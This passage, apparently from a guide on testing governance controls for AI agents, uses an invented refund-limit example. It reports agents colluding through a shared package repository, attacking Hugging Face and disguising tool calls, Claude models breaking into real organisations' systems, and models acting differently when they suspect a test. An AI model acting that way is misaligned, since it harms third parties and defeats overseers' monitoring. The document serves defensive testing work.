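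A checked action can still be wrong, for example if somebody set the gateway's limit too high. The cancellation also counts as checked if the call goes through the gateway, even when the gateway has no rule about cancellations, so a guardscope measurement wouldn't reveal the shop's mistake. The measurement finds actions that never reach a control, such as a script's direct connection to the payment provider.

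The table below counts the predicted outcomes for each placement. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every program's access to files, the network and other programs.

| Where the control sits | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool calls over HTTP | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
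| The same again, with local tool calls also sent through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| That permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| A policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| The kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A probe placed anywhere outside the kernel misses five code paths: operations that the harness carries out directly, contact with a local intermediary, processes that keep running after the call that started them ends, deferred jobs, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. A probe in the kernel misses only tools that work entirely in memory.

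Controls with wider coverage get less information about each action. A gateway can read the name of the tool and the amount of the refund. A control in the kernel can detect that a program connected to the payment provider, but not whether the requested refund was 60 euros or 150, so it can't enforce the shop's limit. It also detects activity from programs unrelated to the agent. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified have narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group. The researchers based most of these classifications on source code or documentation and ran only a few of the products.

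The paper concludes that combining placements outside the kernel gives a control more information but no extra coverage. This is true of the five paths that all those placements miss. However, the paper's predictions suggest that an organization relying on the harness's permission system would gain coverage by blocking direct outgoing connections, which that system doesn't check.

### Comparing a control's records with the kernel's

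guardscope first predicts coverage from a control's source code. This static stage establishes where a developer can install the control, whether it can block actions or only observe them, and which kinds of action it can interpret. For each of the 15 paths, the analysis then asks what the control would have to intercept and what code would show that it does. The answer is "checkable", "not checkable", "conditional" or "uncertain", with the relevant files as evidence.

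The next stage runs a fixed workload of 15 actions, which use only four of the 15 paths. A stored script supplies the actions, so no language model takes part and every run is the same. Before the measurement starts, guardscope submits an action that the policy must refuse, and the run continues only if the control refuses it and records the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would look like one that misses actions.

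During the run, the control records its decisions while a separate sensor records activity at the kernel level. guardscope checks the control's record against the sensor's, which it takes as correct. If the sensor recorded a file change but the control recorded no decision about it, the change bypassed the control. If the control recorded a refusal but the sensor recorded the action taking place, guardscope reports that the refusal failed. The shop's comparison of its audit log with the payment ledger works the same way but covers only payments.

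In these runs, a gateway alone checked only the tool calls over HTTP. When Toyoda and colleagues also blocked direct outgoing connections, the kernel's record confirmed that the network rule prevented both of the workload's direct network actions. A gateway and the harness's permission system together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, used the network or accessed credentials, took effect unchecked. The simple gateway produced the same results with a second harness.

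ActPlane, the only kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, checked seven of the 15 actions and refused one of those seven. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action. They write that the runs confirmed their predictions for the kinds of action they tested. That claim needs qualification for the kernel, because they had predicted that a control there could check both kinds of tool call in the workload. They treat 13 paths as the most that any control in the kernel could check, and ActPlane checks fewer because it monitors only certain kernel operations.

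The workload exercised four of the 15 paths, namely direct operations by the harness, direct network connections, tool calls over HTTP and one kind of local tool call. Across eight placements, that makes 32 of the 120 combinations. The other 88, including every one that depends on the set-up, rest on design analysis alone. (The workload also starts a process, and this bypassed the harness's permission system, which should check programs started by a tool. Toyoda and colleagues apparently count it as a direct operation by the harness.)

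The list of fifteen paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues drew it up from existing harnesses, discussing it with two AI models until all sides agreed, but their agreement doesn't rule out other paths.

### One test for every tool with the same effect

To find the cancellation problem, the tester has to start from the payment and work back to the tools that can cause it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues described such a test in October in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). They wrote the test after finding similar gaps in their own system.

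A monitor for language-model agents that help plan medical evacuations was tested in simulation by its developers. One of its rules keeps casualty records out of places that are not allowed to hold them. The monitor tries each proposed tool call on a copy of the simulated world and lets it proceed only if the result breaks no rule. In 400 randomly varied scenarios for each of two kinds of mission, it missed no attack and refused no legitimate task.

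Kekatos and colleagues also ran three probes against the enforcement mechanism itself, and two of them revealed defects. The team found both defects only after completing the rest of the evaluation, so the published figures come from a rerun with the corrected monitor.

One defect was the same kind of mistake as the shop's. Three of the five tools that could put a record somewhere skipped the check on where records may go. An attack that the monitor blocked through one tool could therefore succeed through another. An audit revealed one of the three unchecked tools, a test that changed the order of the steps revealed another, and the third turned up when a live agent happened to use it. Kekatos and colleagues call these discoveries accidents and say they do not amount to a method for finding such tools.

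A coverage test replaced chance discovery. For every tool that can place a record, the test tries to place one where the rules forbid it and requires a refusal. All five tools now pass.

The other defect concerned permissions. Some actions required an authority to release a record, and the agent had access to the tool that grants such authority, so it could grant itself permission and then use it. This is much as if the refund agent could record Ana's approval of its own refund. The corrected monitor records who granted each permission and ignores any granted by the agent. The remaining probe tested whether explaining a refusal helps an attacker plan the next attempt. Kekatos and colleagues found no effect but warn that their sample was too small to settle the question.

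The shop can write the same kind of test for payouts. For every tool that can make the provider pay, the tester sets up an order for 150 euros, uses the tool to try to refund the full price, and checks that the ledger shows no payout above 100 euros. Each tool also needs its own known-good run. The shop should rerun the test whenever a developer adds a tool, and block the release if the new tool can cause a payout but has no test.

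This leaves combinations of tools untested. For example, one tool might raise the recorded price of an order in small steps, and another might pay out a percentage of that price. Kekatos and colleagues likewise say they can't claim their audit was exhaustive.

### Conditions that random tests rarely meet

A probe can also miss code inside a tool that it does test. Suppose the tool server handles refunds in Swiss francs with older code, and nobody added the limit there. A tester who requests refunds only in euros never runs that code, however many amounts they try.

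Kekatos and colleagues found a fault of this sort in their own monitor. Two operations needed the same permission but looked it up under different names. The handwritten attack did not reveal the mismatch because nobody had granted any permission, so both lookups correctly found nothing. Randomly generated scenarios included 33 legitimate cases with a valid permission, and the monitor refused all of them.

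Random inputs help only if there are enough of them. Suppose that in the tester's pool, one over-limit request in 1,000 is in francs. As with the zero-failure bound, the probability that m independent random draws include none is:

(1 − 0.001)^m

For m = 1,000, about 37% of such tests would miss the fault. The tester needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of at least one request in francs, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

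*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026) derives a limit on how well a tester can estimate a system's risk in real use from its outputs alone. The proof compares a safe system with one that behaves identically except when an input contains a certain trigger. The trigger occurs with probability at most ε in a test and at least δ in real use, and it changes the average harm by L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

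If none of the m test inputs contains the trigger, both systems give the tester the same results, so the tester has to make the same estimate for both. But their true risks differ by at least δL, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that for the less favourable of the two systems, the expected error is at least:

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the shop opens a branch in Switzerland, and 30% of over-limit requests are now in francs. The server pays all of these and refuses all the others, so δ is 0.3 and L is 1. The tester wants to estimate the share of over-limit requests that the server will pay, but still uses the old pool, where ε is 0.001.

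| Random tests | Chance that none is in francs | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.8 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.8 percentage points |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.4 percentage points |

The last column understates how wrong a single test can be. A tester whose sample includes no requests in francs sees no failures and may estimate the risk at zero when it is actually 30%.

Srivastava shows that choosing each input in light of earlier results doesn't help in the worst case, where triggers are scattered among the possible inputs without any pattern. Each new input then has the same chance ε of containing a trigger, so the chance of finding one in m attempts is at most mε. The minimum error in this version is small, at most εL/4 (0.025 percentage points in the example), so the result matters mainly because it rules out a search strategy that finds every possible trigger quickly.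 Srivastava also shows, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that someone with a secret key could activate a trigger at will while a tester without the key would have almost no chance of finding it.

These limits rest on strong assumptions. The harmful system's outputs must be indistinguishable from the safe system's when the trigger is absent, and completely different when it is present. In an extension, Srivastava relaxes the second condition. The tester must also have no access to the system's internals or to data from real use. Srivastava constructs systems that meet these conditions and says the results don't imply that typical models meet them, though a model that can detect when it is being tested might come close.

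A tester can find the fault in the shop's franc code without drawing requests at random and waiting for a rare one. The provider supports a short list of currencies, so the tester can try an over-limit request in each, and the one in francs will expose the missing limit. There is no such short list of inputs to try on a language model, so Srivastava's argument is more relevant to prompt injection than to the refund limit.

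### Ways to widen coverage

An inventory of effects helps testers find paths they have overlooked. The shop can ask its payment provider for every key that can move money, find the programs that hold each key, and then find the tools that call those programs. This search leads to the tool server, and from there to the refund and cancellation tools. In the system that Kekatos and colleagues built, listing the tools by effect and correcting the gaps raised the number of tools with an enforced check from two of five to all five. The shop could also put the limit in the one function that instructs the provider, so that any new tool using that function would have the limit automatically.

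Default-deny network rules block every connection that nobody has expressly permitted, following another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults. In the guardscope analysis, adding such rules to a gateway changes one of the 15 paths from bypassed to prevented, and may stop actions on one more. If only the tool server can reach the payment provider, the rules also block direct connections from programs that nobody thought to list. The external gate in Khan's *Stop Means Stop* relied on a similar restriction. The rules wouldn't stop the cancellation payout, because it comes from the tool server, which has permission to connect.

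Kernel-level records can reveal a connection that took an unexpected route. In principle, a control in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 paths, or 14 with the harness's own controls added. In practice, ActPlane checked seven of 15 actions and loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues report trying. The shop should therefore measure the product it installs. It can use the kernel's records to raise an alarm whenever a program other than the tool server connects to the provider, although the records don't show the amount.

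For faults that depend on the model, *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used the sequence of tools an agent called to guide later attacks. With GPT-4.1, the full method achieved 70.7% of the attack goals in AgentDojo, compared with 37.7% for a black-box baseline. Removing the tool feedback lowered the success rate by 11.1 percentage points.

Source review can find both of the shop's mistakes even if no test happens to trigger them. A reviewer who searches for every call to the payment provider will find the cancellation code, and one who reads the refund code will see that francs take a different branch. The gain is hard to quantify because Toyoda and colleagues give no error rate for their static predictions, and reviewers can misread code or overlook a setting that changes how it runs. The review should therefore produce new probes, such as a cancellation for 150 euros and an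 over-limit refund in francs. If the shop can't read the code of a vendor's gateway, it can ask the vendor for measured results showing which paths the product checks, which Toyoda and colleagues propose that vendors publish.

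## Differences between the test fixture and production

A probe can cover the right code and still pass when production would fail, because it ran on a copy of the system. Suppose the shop has fixed its cancellation tool, and no tool in the test fixture now pays out more than 100 euros. Production runs the same code, but an engineer raised the refund limit there to 1,000 euros during the Christmas rush and nobody changed it back. The probe passes every night, but the live server would still pay a refund of 150 euros.

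### Eight differences and the false passes they cause

| Difference | In the fixture | In production | False pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The limit is 100 euros. | The limit is 1,000 euros. | The fixture refuses 150 euros, and production pays it. |
| Credentials | The agent's key works only at the tool server. | An older key also works at the payment provider. | A script's direct call to the provider fails only in the fixture. |
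| Mocked tools | A fake provider recognises every repeated request. | The real provider treats a retry without the right identifier as a new payment. | The test shows one payout where a customer would get two. |
| Model version | The model is the one from March. | The vendor has since replaced it. | The old model ignores a planted instruction that the new one follows. |
| Data | All orders are new and have a price in euros. | Some orders came from an older shop system and have no currency. | The limit works on every test order but not on the imported ones. |
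| Load and concurrency | One refund runs at a time. | Ana and Ben refund the same kettle at the same moment. | Both calls find no earlier refund, and both succeed. |
| Caches | The server restarts before each test and reads the current permissions. | The server runs for weeks and rereads them once an hour. | Ana's withdrawn permission stops working at once only in the fixture. |
| Time | The certificate for the stop service is new. | The certificate expires after 90 days, and the server then ignores the service. | The kill switch works on the day of the test. |

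Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) is open-source software that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. In May, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* reported that the toolkit allows every action if a developer connects it but forgets to load any policy files. The dashboard still shows the agent as "governed", so missing policies can be harder to notice than incorrect ones. The toolkit does refuse an action when an error occurs during policy evaluation. A tester who deliberately causes such an error in the fixture will therefore see a correct refusal, but this doesn't show whether the production server has any policies loaded.

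A policy that the shop has loaded may still not apply to the production agent. At that time, the toolkit's Python version gave agents identifiers beginning with `did:mesh`, while its TypeScript version used `did:agentmesh`. A rule written for one prefix doesn't match identifiers that begin with the other. If the shop tests a Python agent and runs a TypeScript one, a rule that blocks the agent in the fixture may not block the one in production.

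Testers start each run with a fresh agent so that earlier runs can't affect the result, but a production agent may work through many tasks in one session. Microsoft notes that the toolkit doesn't withdraw an agent's credentials between tasks. An agent that paid a supplier in the morning could still hold the credentials it used when it reads a hostile customer message in the afternoon. To test for this, testers have the agent do several ordinary tasks before the probe.

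A mocked tool behaves the way its developer believes the real tool does. This can make an audit log look more accurate than it is. The toolkit's log records whether the toolkit allowed an action, not whether the action succeeded. If the mocked payment provider pays every refund request, the log and the ledger will always match. The real provider declines some payments, so the production log may list refunds that customers never received.

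The tester won't be able to remove every difference between the fixture and production. It helps to vary each remaining condition inside the fixture and see whether the verdict changes, for example by repeating the permission probe on a server that has been running for a day. If the verdict changes, the organization has to find out which condition holds in production.

### From a valid script to a live session

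*A Green Config Is Not a Working Agent* (Rajiv, 2026), a post from August, organises such checks into five "planes" of evidence. Rajiv developed them for plugins for coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The shop could apply the five planes to its hook, which compares the proposed refund with the 100-euro limit. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call.

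| Plane | What the shop checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The script refuses a 150-euro call that a test supplies. | Production may have another version. |
| Installed state | The reviewed version is present, enabled and unaltered. | The harness may never run it. |
| Live behaviour | The hook ran in a normal session. | A second agent that takes over the case may lack its current state. |
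| Continuity | A new session finds the right case status and next action in the stored records. | That session may not have the access it needs. |
| Authenticated capability | The agent and the hook can log in to the services they need now. | Access may end later. |

Running the hook script directly with a sample call shows only that it gives the right answer for that input. In a live session, the harness must also find the hook, the hook must be enabled, the event that triggers it must occur in that product, and the harness must act on the result. In Codex, someone must also mark certain hooks as trusted before they can run. A direct run tests none of this. If an update changes the format in which the harness expects a refusal, the script can keep passing its tests while the refunds it refuses go through.

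Checks of the installed state can also be too shallow. Rajiv found two plugin caches with the same number of skills (packaged instructions for an agent) but different content, so comparing the counts would not have revealed the mismatch. An update can also remove a file that a running session still points to. Rajiv therefore recommends closing the affected sessions before an update and starting new ones afterwards.

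As evidence of live behaviour, Rajiv asks for a receipt that gives the client program, the event, the installed version and its location, a genuine session identifier and a recent time. The receipt must also link to the client's own record of that session, because otherwise any program that knows the format could forge one. The link helps only if the agent can't edit the session record, which is again the problem of audit separation.

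Rajiv presents the planes as a working method and gives no figures on how often each kind of failure occurs. A receipt establishes that the hook ran but not that it stopped a refund, so the tester still has to send a forbidden call in a live session and read the ledger.

### Conformance of a package and of a deployment

Microsoft (2026) announced its toolkit on 2 April, with more than 9,500 tests across its packages. Microsoft has since added a conformance scheme, and its *AGT Conformance* sets out three levels. Baseline covers policy decisions and the audit log. Standard adds agent identities, delegation, control of tool calls, signed messages between agents and connections to agent frameworks. Advanced adds isolated execution and signing keys kept in protected hardware.

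To claim a level, a developer runs test files that correspond to the toolkit's specifications. Following the instructions, the developer installs the toolkit's packages from a local copy of the source code and runs the tests on them. The tests can show, for example, that the policy engine gives the same decision for the same input and refuses an action after an error. But they don't connect to the shop's tool server or read its policy, so the whole suite could pass on a laptop even if the production server runs without the toolkit.

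The connection to the agent is where a deployment can easily go wrong. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the toolkit attaches to extension points in existing frameworks, such as LangChain's callback handlers. The shop has to attach it correctly and make sure that no refund takes a path around it. These are therefore two separate claims:

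The claim about the package is that this version of the toolkit refuses a call for 150 euros when given a policy with a 100-euro limit. The claim about the deployment is that the shop's production system pays no refund above 100 euros.

Evidence for the package claim gives the shop reason to think a fault in the policy engine is less likely. To support the deployment claim, the shop also needs to know which version and policy are active, test each path to a payout, and observe a refusal in production.

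Even as a test of packages, the scheme has gaps. The documentation menu on Microsoft's *Changelog* page lists ten specifications, but there are only nine test files, and none is named for the protocol for messages between agents. The Standard level requires signed messages and detection of repeated ones, so anyone relying on a Standard claim needs to know which test covers these requirements. Microsoft also lists its TypeScript and .NET versions at Standard, but the tests it names cover three specifications for TypeScript and two for .NET. Neither list includes the audit log, which even Baseline requires.

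A Baseline or Standard claim needs a link to passing test results and at least one production or pilot deployment, though "evaluation counts". Microsoft lists four outside implementations as conformant, but its *Adopters* lists only one of them, from Dayos, under production use and the other three under evaluation or pilot. For an Advanced claim, the developer must provide a hardware measurement from a production or staging run, a sample of the audit log and proof that the signing key stayed in protected hardware. This is better evidence of a working system, but it doesn't show that every agent in the system goes through the toolkit.

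Claims made under version 1.0 of the specifications will remain valid for the specifications they covered after version 2.0 is released. This is reasonable as a statement about the past, and Microsoft asks developers to record the specification version, but a customer could still mistake an old claim for a description of current software. For example, Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares version 3.1.0 of the toolkit with an outside framework for trustworthy agents. It counts 18 requirements as fully met and seven as partially met, although the partial ones in its breakdown add up to six. The conformance page summarises the result as "25/25 requirements" and omits the partial ratings and the toolkit version.

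The toolkit has changed a lot since that April assessment. PyPI (2026), the public registry for Python packages, dates version 3.3.0 to 30 April and version 4.0.0 of the package with the framework connections to 29 May. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's assessment, reports that version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five. By mid-June, Microsoft's *Agent Governance* page on PyPI offered version 4.1.0, still as a public preview whose interfaces may change. An organization that tested version 3.3.0 in April would have had little reason to rely on the result two months later.

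### Test environments that were not isolated

A fixture also has to be separate from production and from other fixtures. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software vulnerabilities. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal package repository. METR understands that this repository wasn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and their cooperation led to the attack on Hugging Face.

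Each agent's isolation thus depended on a shared service that didn't provide it. This would be a problem for a tester even without an attack. If the agents in the shop's prompt injection trials could read each other's notes, one agent's warning about the planted line might protect all the others, and the trials would no longer be independent.

METR also found that agents disguised some of their tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A probe that relied on those transcripts would have recorded commands that never ran.

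Anthropic's failure was simpler. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access. Because of a misunderstanding, Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment had both assumed it was closed. Anthropic writes that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

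Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have helped. With six such runs among 141,006, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including one. Trying to connect to the internet from an affected machine would have shown the open route directly.

The shop should require isolation and give it its own probe. Before each series of tests, the tester uses the agent's network and credentials to try to reach a harmless outside server that the shop owns, the production tool server, and the working folder of another test agent. All three attempts must fail. The tester then repeats each one from a place that has access, to confirm that the attempt itself works. The shop should do this even if a vendor supplies the fixture, since a test agent with a production key would refund real customers.

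### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects this, a probe will underestimate how often it misbehaves in production.

Suppose the model suspects a test in 60% of the shop's prompt injection trials. It follows the planted line in 1% of those trials and in 10% of the others. The overall rate in the fixture is then:

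0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

If the model never suspects a test in production, the rate there will be 10%, even with the same messages. More trials would only make the 4.6% estimate more precise.

Published observations from 2026 show that models form such beliefs and that these can be wrong. The models Anthropic released in November voiced suspicion more often than its other recent models (see the discussion of prompt injection). But in the three incidents, the models mostly mistook real systems for simulated ones.

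| Model | Runs | What the model concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, and in two of them decided that the company must be part of the exercise. | It continued in all four. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was in a simulation. | It published a malicious software package. |
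| Internal research model | 1 | It first assumed a simulation, then concluded that the target was real. | It stopped after reaching that conclusion. |

Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic warns that these incidents were not a controlled comparison, and six runs can't establish how often any model makes such mistakes. The incidents also involved hacking exercises, where the task is to attack a realistic target. They do show that a model's belief about its surroundings can affect whether it causes harm.

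The tool server's refund limit, its signature check and the log store's access rules don't depend on whether the model believes it is being tested, and a tester can probe them without a model. Ordinary software can still behave differently in tests, for example if a developer wrote code that applies the limit only in "test mode", but somebody can find that by reading the code or comparing settings.

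Resistance to prompt injection depends on the model's behaviour, as does any stop that relies on the agent obeying a message. To test these controls, the tester can make one version of the fixture obviously artificial and another as much like production as possible, then compare the pass rates. A large difference suggests that the fixture's appearance affects the result. If the rates match, the model may have ignored the difference, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Counting the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't settle this, because the model may suspect a test without writing so.

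### Probing production without harm

The most direct way to deal with differences is to run some probes in production. The shop can create a customer account there, buy a 150-euro coffee machine with its own card and ask the tool server to refund 100.01 euros. If the live limit is wrong, the payout goes back to the shop, which loses at most a transaction fee. A 60-euro refund for another test order is the known-good run.

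The tester does the known-bad run, with the refund limit switched off, only in the fixture. Switching off the limit in production would leave every real refund unprotected, and switching it off for one account would add special code that the other accounts don't use. The production result therefore relies partly on the fixture, where the tester has shown that the probe recognises a payout above the limit.

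Before the probe runs, the people responsible for payments should agree on written limits. For the shop, these might be:

- only three named test accounts, all paying out to the shop's own card
- no request above 101 euros, and no more than ten requests a day
- no probes during sales or system maintenance
- a named person on duty who can stop the test and reverse any payout
- permission from the payment provider, whose systems the test also uses

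Software should enforce these limits wherever possible. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where its models could search. A written limit might have helped, but a payment card that rejects amounts above 101 euros would work even if the tester's program had a bug.

Some probes are too disruptive to run often in production. A stand-down drill on the whole fleet, for instance, halts real customers' refunds, so the shop might run it in production once or twice a year and otherwise use a fixture with realistic load.

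#### Test actions that look like ordinary ones

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, May 2026) proposes a way for users to test a governance service they don't fully trust. The service, called the Provider, registers users and their agents and decides which agents may contact each other. An attacker who controls part of the Provider could ignore its rules while returning normal-looking answers.

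The proposed auditor has no special access. In each cycle, it takes four actions for which it knows the correct answer:

1. It tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider must reject.
2. It registers an agent, revokes it and tries to access it, which must fail.
3. It registers two agents that may not communicate and checks that the Provider keeps them apart.
4. It registers two agents that may communicate and checks that they can.

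The last action is a known-good run. In performance tests on the most common kind of request, a system with this auditing handled about 85% as many requests as one without it.

Laws and colleagues also calculate how long detection takes. Let α be the share of actions that the Provider handles maliciously, q the probability that a check detects such an attack, m the number of checks per cycle and δ the time between cycles. If the checks are independent, the probability of detection in one cycle is:

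s = 1 − (1 − αq)^m

The expected time to detection is δ/s, where δ is the time between cycles and s is the chance that a cycle detects the attack. With four checks per cycle, perfect detection and an attack on 1% of actions, s is about 3.9%. Detection would then take about 25 hours on average with hourly cycles, or a little over six minutes with a cycle every 15 seconds. For a 95% chance of detection, the auditor needs 299 checks, or 75 cycles.

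These figures hold only if the Provider can't tell the auditor from other users. If it can, it may behave correctly only during audits, as a model may when it detects signs of a test. Laws and colleagues therefore want auditors to use the normal software, realistic timing and ordinary-looking accounts. The formula also depends on attacks being random. An attacker who interferes only with Ana's agents could go undetected in an audit that uses Ben's, however many checks the auditor runs.

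This creates a practical conflict for the shop, because its finance department has to know which refunds are tests. The shop can keep the list of test refunds in the finance department and out of the tool server and its database, so that neither can treat the test accounts differently.

An outside audit also can't always locate the fault. If the Provider lets two agents communicate when a rule forbids it, the component that makes access decisions may have ignored the rule, or the database may have supplied a false version of it, and the auditor gets the same answer either way. Laws and colleagues propose separate monitoring inside the service, which can compare incoming requests with the traffic between these components and with the stored data. If production pays the shop's 100.01-euro refund, an engineer has to check whether the tool server read the wrong limit or failed to apply the right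 one. Neither the auditing nor the monitoring is designed to detect a Provider that copies private data.

### Changes that require a new run

A production probe is also evidence only about the system as it was when the probe ran. The shop should decide in advance which changes make an earlier result out of date.

| Change | Probes to repeat |
|---|---|
| A limit, policy file or other setting | Server-side authorization, including amounts just above and below the limit |
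| The model, its standing instructions or its filters | Resistance to prompt injection, with the real model |
| The harness, gateway or a plugin | All six controls, in newly started sessions |
| A new tool, credential or network route | Authorization for every tool that can pay, and isolation of the fixture |
| Employee roles or the login system | Identity propagation, including delayed jobs |
| The log store or the format of its entries | Audit separation and reconstruction |
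| More agents or much more traffic | The kill switch and the log under peak load |
| A payment provider's new interface | Retries, duplicate refunds and the reading of the ledger |

The tester can narrow this list when somebody can explain why a change doesn't affect a control. For example, changing a colour in Ana's order screen doesn't require a kill switch drill. If nobody can say what an update changed, it is safer to repeat everything.

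People forget to report changes, so software should look for them. Each time it runs the probes, the shop can store a fingerprint of the settings, permissions and software versions in production. A program can then recompute the fingerprint daily and mark the probe results as out of date if it has changed. This would have caught the Christmas change to 1,000 euros within a day.

A fingerprint stays the same when the vendor changes a model without renaming it, or when a certificate nears its expiry date. The shop therefore also needs to run probes on a schedule, perhaps daily for the production refund probe and weekly for the fixed set of prompt injection messages. An incident should also trigger a new run, even if nothing appears to have changed, because it may have exposed an unrecorded difference.

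## How to report a result and who can rely on it

A useful record lets another person work out the verdict from the evidence and repeat the run. The shop's accountant, its payment provider and a company thinking of buying the same agent know only what the tester wrote down. If that is just "Refund limit: pass", they can't check the verdict, or tell whether the tester called the tool server or only asked the model, or whether somebody has changed the limit since.

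### A complete report on the refund limit

The report below describes an invented production probe and contains every field that such a record needs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The shop pays no single refund above 100.00 euros. |
| Predicate | A violation has occurred if, within 24 hours of a request, the test account's ledger shows a captured payout of more than 100.00 euros. |
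| System and versions | Production, with tool server 4.2.1 and gateway 2.8.0. No model took part, because the tester sent the calls directly. |
| Configuration | A limit of 100.00 euros, read from the running server before and after the run. Fingerprint of all settings: 8c1e. |
| Action paths exercised | The refund tool and the cancellation tool, both through the gateway, in euros, with Ana's token. |
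| Known paths not exercised | Direct calls to the tool server, other currencies, batch refunds, delayed jobs, and other programs that hold a key to the payment provider. |
| Trials | Six, each on a new order: 60.00, 100.00 and 100.01 euros with each tool. |
| Observation point | The payment provider's ledger, exported by the finance department. |
| Known-good runs | Both tools paid 60.00 and 100.00 euros. |
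| Known-bad run | On 13 November, in the fixture, with the same versions and the limit off, both tools paid 100.01 euros and the probe reported a failure. |
| Verdict | Pass. The server refused both requests for 100.01 euros as over the limit, and no payout above 100.00 euros appeared. |
| Raw evidence | The calls and responses, the ledger export, the settings and the oracle program, all in the finance archive with their SHA-256 hashes. |
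| Date and tester | 16 November 2026, 9:40, to 17 November, 10:00. The shop's own payments team. |
| Expiry | 24 November 2026, or earlier if the limit, the tool server, the gateway or the provider's interface changes, or if a developer adds a tool that can pay. |

The accountant can check the verdict using the predicate and the ledger export, without access to the system. If the export stopped at midnight, it would cover about 14 of the 24 hours, and the verdict should have been inconclusive. An engineer with access could repeat the same six calls. A reader with neither the evidence nor access is relying on the payments team's word, so the record has to name the team.

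Testers will be tempted to leave out the paths they didn't test, because listing them makes a pass look weaker. Without that list, a reader may assume that the probe covered an untested case, such as refunds in francs. The list can include only the untested paths that the tester knows about.

Six trials are enough here because the server compares each amount with a fixed limit. A report on prompt injection needs the fuller details about trials and attackers described earlier. Reid and colleagues note that, for language-model agents, success across repeated trials often matters more than the ability to succeed under given conditions.

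The expiry date of 24 November is a judgement. Nothing in particular happens to the tool server that day, but the longer the shop waits, the more likely an unnoticed change becomes.

### Three wordings of the same pass

The shop might summarise this result for a customer in any of these ways:

| Too strong | Supported | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| "The refund agent cannot pay out more than 100 euros." | "On 16 November 2026, our production server refused refunds of 100.01 euros through the refund and cancellation tools, and no payout above 100 euros followed within 24 hours." | "The refund agent has passed governance testing." |

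"Cannot" covers every currency, every route to the provider and every future date. Six calls in euros don't establish that, though it may be true and the shop may have other grounds for believing it. If the server still handles francs with old code, for example, the strong wording is false even though the supported wording is still true.

The shop's vague claim about "governance testing" is hard to refute because it names no requirement. A customer could take it to mean that the shop has tested the kill switch. If the agent then keeps paying after a stop, the shop can reply that it meant only the refund limit.

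The supported wording is too clumsy for a website. The shop can keep most of its value with a shorter version, such as "Refund limit tested on two tools in production, 16 November 2026", and a link to the full record. The shop can also say that it expects a request for 150 euros to fail in the same way, provided it presents this as an inference from how the server compares amounts.

### Design and operating effectiveness

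Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operating effectiveness. The design is adequate if the control would meet the requirement when it works as intended. The control operates effectively if it worked as intended throughout a stated period. A control can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, a limit that applies only to the refund tool can work as intended all year, but its design is inadequate if it doesn't stop cancellations from paying out 150 euros. A limit that covers every payout is well designed, but it didn't operate effectively if an engineer raised it to 1,000 euros over Christmas.

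SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine the controls of service companies, come in two types for this reason. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often several months. The shop's probe gives some evidence of both design and operation, but only for one day.

Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, guidance for organizations that handle sensitive US government information, describe an assurance case, which organizes evidence from several sources into an argument that a claim about a system is true. Their assessors examine documents and mechanisms, interview people and run tests. For the refund limit, each kind of evidence can find faults that the six calls would miss:

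- A design review compares the requirement with the list of tools and keys that can move money. It could reveal that a separate voucher program can pay customers without going through the tool server.
- Source access lets a reviewer see the branch for francs, and whether one function applies the limit to both tools or each tool has its own copy.
- Interviews can establish who may raise the limit and whether anyone would notice.
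- Records from operation show what happened to real refunds on the days when nobody ran a probe.

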